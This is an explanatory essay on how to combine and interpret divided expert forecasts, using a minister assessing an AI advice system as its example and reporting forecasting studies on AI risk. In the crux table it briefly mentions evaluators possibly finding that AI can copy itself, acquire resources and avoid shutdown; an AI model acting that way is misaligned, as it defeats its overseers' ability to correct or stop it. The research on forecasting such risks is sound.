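The median is the middle answer once the answers are in order. People like it because a few extreme answers can't move it much, but on an evenly divided panel a single expert can move it a long way. On this panel, the 50th expert says 2% and the 51st says 50%. Any number between them could be the median, and by convention people take the midpoint, 26%. If one expert moved from 50% to 2%, the median would fall to 2%, and if one moved the other way, it would rise to 50%. Either change would shift the other two results by half a point or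 less.

The rules also make different assumptions. The average suits someone who thinks one camp has the right probability but can't tell which. If the camps rely on incompatible theories, and each theory has an even chance of being correct, the chance of danger is halfway between 2% and 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the average with the example of an outsider who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

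Taking the geometric mean treats each expert's odds as a measure of how strong their evidence is, and averages that strength. Taking the median assumes only that experts are about as likely to guess too high as too low.

The average and the geometric mean also respond differently to new evidence. In the earlier example of camps at 90% and 10%, a trial result nine times as likely if the danger is real raised the average from 50% to only 74%. The geometric mean rises to 90%, the same answer as updating the pooled 50%. The average is lower because it still weights both camps equally, although the camp that expected danger predicted the result better. If the minister began by trusting them equally, she should now give that camp 82% of the weight, which raises the average to 90% too.

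### Rare catastrophes

The choice of rule matters little when all the answers are moderate, and a great deal when some are close to zero.

| What the two halves say | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 2% and 50% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% and 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

When the lower half of the panel moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average hardly changes, because the two estimates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The geometric mean falls by two thirds, because that half's odds have fallen to a tenth of what they were. If the event would cost $10 billion, the original average of 10% means an expected loss of $1 billion, and the original geometric mean of 1.6% means about $160 million.

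An answer of 0.01% lowers the geometric mean just as much when it is a mistake as when the expert has good reasons for it, and people are bad at stating very small probabilities. A single answer of 0% reduces the pooled probability to zero, whatever the other 99 experts say, so analysts have to replace zeros with some small number. Suppose 90 experts say 10% and ten say 0%. The result is 6.5% if the analyst replaces the zeros with 0.1%, and 3.4% if she replaces them with one in a million. The average is about 9% either way.

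### Pushing the average away from 50%

Averages can be too cautious when each expert holds only part of the evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, 2/3 is still the best estimate. If they saw different flips of the same coin and both landed heads, the best estimate is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can work out the right pooled answer from their forecasts alone.

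Extremising corrects for this problem by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, for example by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%. In the coin example, a power of 2 turns 2/3 into 4/5. But a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. If half of a panel says 90% and the other half says 10%, the average is 50%, and the minister can't change it by extremising.

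For an average other than 50%, the decision maker has to choose how far to push it away from 50%. According to Satopää and colleagues, the push should be larger when there are many forecasters with expert knowledge and varied backgrounds, and smaller when they work together, share sources or face a difficult problem. AI experts share much of their evidence, which is a reason to push less. Analysts can also choose the amount that would have most improved a set of past forecasts, but it may fit chance features of that set and do worse on the next one.

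Extremising can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one in ten comparable systems has failed, and two experts who know this each find separate evidence that multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25, raising their estimates to 20%. Together, their evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to about 5:9, or 36%. Extremising their average of 20% with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 11%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, recommend moving the average away from what someone would expect before seeing any of the forecasters' evidence. Here that is 10%, so the correction should raise the estimate.

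The same mistake could affect the panel divided between 2% and 50%. Extremising its average away from 50% lowers it from 26% to 17%, even though 26% is already well above the failure rate of comparable systems. If the experts are overconfident, their average may instead need to move closer to 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremising and examines when each correction is appropriate.

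### When agreement justifies more confidence

Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague has independently reached the same conclusion and is 96% confident. If the doctor averages the two figures, her confidence falls to 96.5%, even though her colleague agrees with her.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds instead. If two people have credences p and q, both should move to

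pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 776 to 1, or 99.9%, which is higher than either doctor's own figure. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. It makes sense here because two doctors are very unlikely to make the same mistake independently. When two people disagree, the one with the stronger opinion has more influence, so credences of 40% and 90% combine to give 86%. Equally strong opposing opinions, such as 30% and 70%, cancel out to 50%.

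In its simplest form, the rule treats a credence of 50% as no evidence, so one expert at 2% and one at 50% combine to give 2%. Two such pairs give 0.04%. This is hard to accept if an expert who says 50% has seen alarming results from a kind of system that usually works. Easwaran and colleagues therefore allow for a different break-even point, the credence that counts as no evidence. If the minister sets it at 10%, the failure rate of comparable systems, one pair gives 15.5% instead of 2%.

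The rule also assumes that the experts reached their opinions independently. Three independent credences of 80%, 60% and 60% combine to give 90%. If the last two people have shared their evidence and moved to 69% each, multiplying all three odds counts that evidence twice and gives 95%. One remedy is to raise each person's odds to a power below 1. If five experts provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the power is 3/5.

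The geometric mean of odds treats the whole panel as one person, while the simplest form of the multiplying rule treats every member as an independent source. Extremising the geometric mean usually falls between the two.

Multiplying can also take into account how much evidence is behind each opinion. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when people give their opinions about an objective chance, such as a failure rate, the method in effect adds one person's evidence to the other's. Suppose one expert has seen a system fail once in 50 trials and another has seen it fail ten times in 20 similar trials. Their failure rates are 2% and 50%, which average 26%, but their combined evidence is 11 failures in 70 trials, or about 16%. For this to work, each expert has to say how probable they consider every possible failure rate, because an answer of 2% alone doesn't show whether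 it is based on 50 trials or 5,000. The paper finds that laypeople can sometimes use the method to resolve disagreements between experts.

### Weighting experts by their test results

The minister could also give more weight to the experts who judge uncertainty best. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to do this in the late 1980s. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median, a low figure they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

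The organisers then score each expert on calibration and informativeness. If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers fall between the low and high figures, half of them on each side of the median. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much as the expert did. For example, if five out of ten true answers fall outside an expert's ranges, the score is close to zero, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 500 tests. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can get a high weight by giving ranges that include almost anything. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get no weight at all.

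*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which luck alone would produce less than once in a million times. The advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated, scoring an average of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

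The same data also show the value of asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions, which requires no test questions when the weights are equal.

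Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is especially misleading when the panel is divided. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. That range looks precise, but both experts think the true value is almost certainly outside it.

Researchers dispute how well performance weights work on questions that were not used to calculate them. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that early tests gave uneven results. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a 2008 study by Clemen, in which Cooke's method gave more informative but less well calibrated forecasts than equal weights, and a 2009 study by Lin and Cheng, which found that the two performed similarly. Such tests are difficult because most panels answer few test questions. If a panel answers ten, organisers might use eight to set the weights,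 leaving only two to check them. The newer tests make up for this by covering many panels, but they score forecasts by the product of calibration and informativeness, the same measure the method uses to set its weights. A minister who mainly wants to avoid an unpleasant surprise may care more about calibration, where equal weights did slightly better.

An even split doesn't show that a panel is poor. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 large panels and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

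The main difficulty with AI questions is finding good test questions. Resources' *respectability looming for expert judgment* explains that the science and engineering tradition usually asks about ten carefully selected experts about continuous quantities. AI surveys often ask about single events that have never happened. Last year's test scores make poor test questions because some experts will remember them. Next year's scores are better, but skill at forecasting them is a poor guide to who is right about long-term risks.

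The minister's own question is easier because other departments may have unpublished trials of similar systems. She could ask her experts to estimate how often those systems gave wrong advice. If one side did much better, performance weights would give its answers most of the weight, and the panel would no longer be evenly split. If both sides did equally well, the split would stay much as it was.

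### Whether to report one number at all

Some specialists think a divided panel's opinions should not be combined into a single number. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan draws on many elicitations about climate and energy and generally prefers to show the range of the experts' judgements. If experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined result may not represent anyone's opinion. For example, no expert on the panel divided between 2% and 50% believes either of the combined estimates, 26% or 12.5%.

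Morgan also warns against feeding combined judgements into a non-linear model, one whose results don't change in proportion to its inputs. Suppose half of the experts expect the system to give wrong advice to 1% of claimants, the other half expect 9%, and the appeals office can cope with up to 6%. A planner who uses the average, 5%, predicts no backlog, although half of the experts' forecasts imply one. Running the model separately for each expert shows both the risk of a backlog and which theory it came from, while the full combined distribution would show only the risk.

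Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that when experts' judgments are hard to combine, analysts should look for another kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula. He thought that too much climate analysis was designed for an imaginary "benevolent world dictator" who needed a single answer. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, makes the related point that large differences between experts may reveal separate schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out what each school would mean for the decision.

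The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, and the minister cares only about the expected cost. If she buys it, she is acting as though the chance of the loss is at least 5%, and if she refuses, as though it is at most 5%. By stating her probability and how she reached it, she lets other people check her reasoning. It also doesn't matter that no expert believes 26%, because the figure describes the uncertainty of someone who can't tell which camp is right.

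But a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some level, and the minister can sometimes tell which without pooling the experts' answers. If a safeguard is worth buying whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, both halves of the panel would support it. If it is worth buying only above 20%, the average of 26% is high enough to justify it, but the geometric mean of 12.5% is not. An adviser who reports only one of these numbers has made the decision for her, so she needs to see both, along with the experts' original answers.

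## Finding out why a panel is divided

Pooling the experts' judgments gives the minister a number but doesn't show her why they disagree. To find out, someone has to ask them for their reasons without letting them talk each other into an answer.

### Private estimates before and after a discussion

In a structured elicitation, the organisers first word the question so precisely that a person who knew all the facts could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the system give bad advice?" fails this test. "Will it give seriously wrong advice to more than one claimant in a hundred between January and June, as judged by two senior clerks?" comes much closer. Each expert then studies the evidence alone and gives a private estimate with reasons. The organisers show everyone the estimates without names, the experts exchange arguments, and each gives a second private estimate.

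In the classic Delphi method, the experts never meet. A coordinator passes their anonymous answers and comments between them in rounds until the answers stop changing. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) replaces most of those rounds with a conversation. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes experts giving anonymous estimates before and after a facilitated discussion. The organisers then combine the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, written for conservation researchers, suggests that most elicitation in their field is still informal because structured methods take too much time and money.

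Delphi protects a junior researcher who disagrees with a famous one, because neither knows who wrote what. But two people can misread each other's written comments for several rounds, when a conversation could clear up the misunderstanding in minutes. The junior researcher may find it harder to object in conversation, though.

Suppose the minister's panel still divides 50 to 50 in the second private round. She can then largely rule out that people misread the question, or that one half had never heard the other half's reasons. But both halves may still lack the same evidence, or the two halves may be using a word differently without noticing. She should also compare each expert's answers in the two rounds, not just the totals. If 20 experts moved from yes to no and another 20 moved from no to yes, the total is the same, but many of her experts have no settled opinion.

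Agreement in the second round can also mislead the minister. Suppose five experts begin at 20% and five at 80%, and all ten say 50% after the discussion. They may have learned from each other, or they may have moved to the middle to avoid defending an outlying number. Showing experts the group's median can move them toward the middle even if they never meet. The minister can ask each expert to write down which argument or fact changed their estimate. If most can't name one, she should keep the first estimates and treat the agreement as conformity.

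### What conditional forecasts reveal

When a split survives the discussion, the organisers can ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. Suppose two of the minister's experts, Ruth and Samir, put the danger at 70% and 30%. She is planning a trial on unusual claims, so she asks each of them how likely the system is to fail it, and how likely the danger is if the system fails and if it passes. Their answers have to fit the equation

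P(danger) = P(fail) × P(danger if it fails) + P(pass) × P(danger if it passes)

Very different answers fit the same 70% and 30%.

| | Ruth | Samir |
|---|---|---|
| *If they disagree about the trial's result* | | |
| Chance that the system fails | 75% | 25% |
| Danger if it fails | 90% | 90% |
| Danger if it passes | 10% | 10% |
| *If they disagree about what the result means* | | |
| Chance that the system fails | 50% | 50% |
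| Danger if it fails | 80% | 40% |
| Danger if it passes | 60% | 20% |

If they disagree only about the result, the trial will end their dispute, because both will move to 90% or both to 10%. If they disagree about what the result means, they will still be 40 points apart after the trial, whether it succeeds or fails. In that case, the minister would do better to ask Samir why a failed trial would leave him at only 40%.

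A crux is a narrower question whose answer would change what someone believes about the larger one. The trial is a crux for both experts in either case, but it brings their views closer only if they agree about what it shows.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. The institute then looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to find out what evidence would change their minds.

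The researchers recruited 22 people, 11 skeptical and 11 concerned about the risk from AI. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected them to say more than 10%. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

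Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

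The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that drop was unrelated to the debate. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other out. But it doesn't rule that theory out, because people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and several people on each side complained that the other had misunderstood them.

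### The cruxes they tested

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The table shows each group's median answers for four of the questions that resolve by 2030. The median for each answer can come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

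| Possible event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned: AI catastrophe if it happens / if not | Skeptics: AI catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
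| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, using false names. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so the gap would widen. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 19.2.

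Together, Blake's and Yael's forecasts put the chance of such a finding at about 22%, so they should expect a gap of roughly 21.7 points in 2030, one point less than they started with. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the crux removes 5.35% of the gap.

A single question could hardly have changed the skeptics' estimates much more, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate above 1%. The researchers also didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the cruxes might together explain more of the gap than any one of them does.

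Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would on average drive the groups further apart. The concerned participants would be greatly reassured if those researchers became less worried and more worried if they didn't, while the median skeptic would ignore them. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think each group looks to people like itself mostly because people expect those they trust to respond to good evidence, but they can't rule out that people simply defer to their peers.

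Conditional forecasts like these can be unreliable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if there were two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. The concerned participants also expected new policies to have little effect on their views, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how policymakers were reacting.

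### Where the two sides parted

Despite their different headline numbers, the groups made similar forecasts about some of AI's long-term effects. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

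One of the concerned participants said the two sides start from different lists. Skeptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned people do the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. The two sides can't use a forecast about 2030 to decide which list to start from.

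One nearly even split ran across the groups. The participants considered what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was near. They drew opposite conclusions from the same event, as Ruth and Samir would if they disagreed about what the trial means.

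### What has happened to the cruxes since

One of the questions, forecast in spring 2023, now has an answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list of mathematical problems as one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The proof meets the condition more than three years before the deadline. The concerned group had thought this less likely than the skeptics did. If AI solved such a problem, the median forecast of a catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics, so participants who reacted as they had predicted would still be nearly 20 percentage points apart.

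The question about copying, resources and shutdown closes at the end of 2030, or sooner if evaluators report all three abilities. Most of the other questions also run until 2030, including whether superforecasters and alignment researchers will have changed their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the institute team's journal article about the project.

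### A pilot that narrowed one gap and left another

In August 2025, METR reported a small study, run with the same institute, of whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. Eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters forecast growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, that counts as a fourfold increase. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

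The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. This suggests that the groups had differed mainly over whether AI would get that good, and much less over how that would affect AI research. Forecasters were also asked to suppose that AI beat human experts on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, but this gave them little new information because many already expected that result by 2027.

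The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd if month-long projects are strong evidence. Some experts may have already expected such systems. With only eight experts, the median can also stay nearly the same when individuals change their views in opposite directions.

The same method failed to narrow the gap over effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but they remained far apart. In their written reasons, experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up meant AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they cited physical limits and human intervention as reasons to doubt that AGI would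 have such effects. Part of the gap may therefore come from people imagining different things when they read the condition, and a more exact description of the AI could remove that part. Eighteen people are too few to establish how common either view is, but their answers show what a larger study should examine.

### An hour with the case for alarm

The people in these projects already knew a good deal about AI or forecasting. Newcomers may change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

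Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event and could match the answers of 89 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
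|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This pattern would be expected if some people hold lower estimates because they haven't heard the arguments. But the newcomers had started with estimates much like everyone else's. The event raised their estimates above those of people who knew the subject better, creating a disagreement between the groups where there had been almost none. The newcomers' shift also doesn't show that the arguments are right, because a persuasive talk on the other side might have moved them back.

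The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their average estimate before the talk was already 50.5%, compared with 16% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers afterward, even anonymously. The study had no comparison group, and one of the investigators gave the talk. The group of experts was also small, so the 20% who lowered their estimates were only two people.

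### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect

So far, the minister has needed her experts' reasons, but the method proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) needs only one extra number from each person. Respondents answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. The organisers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

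The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular. Asking people how sure they were wouldn't have helped, because both sides were about equally confident.

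Suppose half of all experts would notice worrying signs if the minister's system were dangerous, and 20% would if it were safe. The experts know these rates, start with even odds of danger, and vote yes only if they notice such signs. The vote splits evenly. Each yes voter now thinks the danger is 71% likely, and so expects 41% of the panel to vote yes. Each no voter puts the danger at 38% and expects about 32%. The average prediction is 36%. Because the actual share is higher, at 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is that the system is dangerous.

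If the experts were more easily alarmed, the same vote would lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose 80% would notice worrying signs in a dangerous system and 50% in a safe one. By the same reasoning, their predictions of the yes vote would average about 64%. The actual share of 50% would be lower, so the rule would pick "safe". Without the predictions, the minister would have needed a record of past alarms to know which kind of experts she had.

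Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, including US state capitals, skin lesions that dermatologists had to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted votes close to even. In theory, if respondents reason ideally, the rule always picks the best answer given their evidence, but that answer will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

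In the 2022 language survey, Michael and colleagues collected predictions of this kind by asking respondents to place the share who would agree with each statement in one of five bands, such as 40–60%. They were looking for false beliefs about the field and found many. Researchers greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem, and they underestimated support for ideas from linguistics.

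The rule gives a questionable answer on one of the survey's own even splits. Respondents divided almost evenly on whether solving some important problems will require building representations of linguistic structure into the systems. They had expected less agreement, so "yes" was surprisingly popular and is the answer the rule selects. Systems without such structure have advanced very quickly since then, which casts doubt on that answer but doesn't prove the statement false, because it has no deadline.

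Prelec and colleagues recommend their rule even for claims that nobody can verify, but it works only if the true answer influences how people vote and respondents have a fair idea of how. Votes on whether language models understand language may depend on what people mean by "understand". Respondents may also misjudge their colleagues' views because one camp is louder at conferences and on social media. The quieter camp's view would then look surprisingly popular whether or not it was correct. The bands also make the rule hard to apply to a close vote, since someone who ticked 40–60% might have expected either side to win. On many questions, then, the predictions may mostly reflect how well the minister's experts know one another, but she can use the rule with some confidence on questions like those in its tests, where a few experts know a fact the others lack.

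### Tests for assigning a split to its cause

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The minister can look for similar causes of disagreement in her own panel. She should start with the easiest test and apply the next one only to the disagreement that the first doesn't explain.

1. Give randomly chosen halves of the panel different wordings of the question. If the split changes by more than chance allows, wording accounts for at least that much of it.
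2. Ban the disputed word and ask both sides what they expect the system to do. If their forecasts now match, they were using different definitions.
3. Ask for ranges and conditional forecasts. If most of the uncertainty is within experts, and both sides agree on what each possible trial result would mean, they are missing evidence that a trial could supply.
4. Look for confident experts who would draw different conclusions from the same result. They hold rival models, and the minister should ask them for the earliest event on which their predictions differ.
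5. Fix the facts and ask for a recommendation. For example, suppose that the system gives seriously wrong advice to 2% of claimants, clerks do so to 1%, and the system cuts the wait for an answer from six weeks to a day. Experts who accept all of this and still disagree about whether to use it differ in their values.

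## Deciding while experts remain divided

The minister may run all of these tests and still have a divided panel when she has to decide. She can let the system answer claimants on its own, or pay clerks to check every reply. Whether the division matters depends on how much the checks cost and how much harm they would prevent.

### The action threshold

Suppose the checks cost C and completely prevent a loss of L if the system is dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, the minister can expect to lose p × L without the checks, and she pays C with them. The checks are worth buying when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as

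p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. If the checks cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 1%. Experts who put the danger at 2% and experts who put it at 40% should both advise her to run the checks, so she can hire the clerks without waiting for the experts to agree.

If the loss is only $20 million, the threshold rises to 5%. Now a camp that puts the danger at 1% and a camp that puts it at 20% disagree about what she should do. If she thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right probability, her own probability is the average of the two, 10.5%. Her expected loss without the checks is then $2.1 million, so she should pay $1 million for them. Combining the two estimates by the geometric mean of their odds would instead give 4.8%, just below the threshold.

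### What it is worth to know which camp is right

The value of information is how much the minister could lower her expected costs by learning something before she chooses. If she learned that the 1% camp was right, she would skip the checks and expect to lose $0.2 million. If the 20% camp was right, she would pay $1 million for the checks. The average of the two is $0.6 million, which is $0.4 million less than buying the checks straight away. She should therefore pay up to $0.4 million, or 40% of the cost of the checks, for a study that settles which camp is right.

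Few studies are that conclusive. A study that picks the right camp 90% of the time is worth $0.21 million to her, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth only $0.02 million. A study that is right less than about 79% of the time is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave her probability above 5%, and she would buy the checks anyway. For the same reason, even a perfect study is worth nothing for this decision when the loss is $100 million and the camps say 2% and 40%.

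Waiting for a study also leaves claimants unprotected. Suppose the decision covers ten years, the danger is the same each year, and the $1 million pays for a checking office that she can't resell. A year's wait costs her $0.21 million in expected losses. She then either builds the office for $1 million or, if the 1% camp is right, accepts a remaining expected loss of $0.18 million. Her average total is $0.8 million, compared with $1 million for building now. This advantage disappears after two years, so if the study would take longer than that, she should build the office at once.

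The answer changes if she can hire the clerks for $0.1 million a year and let them go at any time. Her best plan is then to start the checks now, run the study for a year, and stop the checks if the result is reassuring. This would cost $0.64 million on average, compared with $0.75 million for waiting a year without checks.

Some decisions are hard to reverse. If a minister dismisses the only clerks who know the benefit rules well enough to catch mistakes, she may be unable to restore that oversight later. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. In such cases, the cautious choice is to keep the clerks or hold back the weights until the evidence arrives.

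### Choosing without weighing the camps

The minister may be unwilling to say how much she trusts each camp, or she may hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Manski (2026), an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that policymakers can choose sensibly without accepting one of several theories that fit the data equally well. He criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

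The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which Manski has applied to many policy problems, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The minister's regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice she could have made had she known which theory was right.

| Expected cost, in millions | If the 1% camp is right | If the 20% camp is right | Worst cost | Largest regret |
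|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every reply | $1.0 | $1.0 | $1.0 | $0.8 |
| No checks | $0.2 | $4.0 | $4.0 | $3.0 |

Both rules recommend the checks, but their recommendations would differ if the more worried camp said 6% instead of 20%. Going without checks could then cost up to $1.2 million, slightly more than the checks, so maximin would still recommend buying them. But the largest regret would be $0.8 million with the checks and $0.2 million without, so minimax regret would recommend going without them.

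Maximin recommends the checks if even one expert's estimate is above the threshold, even when the other 99 experts say the danger is negligible. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews models of the climate and the economy, says that maximin is often too conservative and that minimax regret is less so.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness, though. In a choice between two options like these, it means acting whenever the midpoint between the lowest and highest probability is above the threshold. It therefore leads to the same decision as giving both camps equal weight, even if one camp has 99 members and the other has one.

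Adding an option that nobody wants can also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the camps say 1% and 6%, and a contractor offers a deal that would cost $3 million if the 1% camp is right and $0.1 million if the 6% camp is. The minister rejects the deal because its largest regret is $2.8 million. But because the deal would cost so little if the 6% camp is right, it raises the largest regret from having no checks to $1.1 million, which is more than the $0.9 million for the checks. The rule now recommends buying the checks, though nothing about the system or the clerks has changed.

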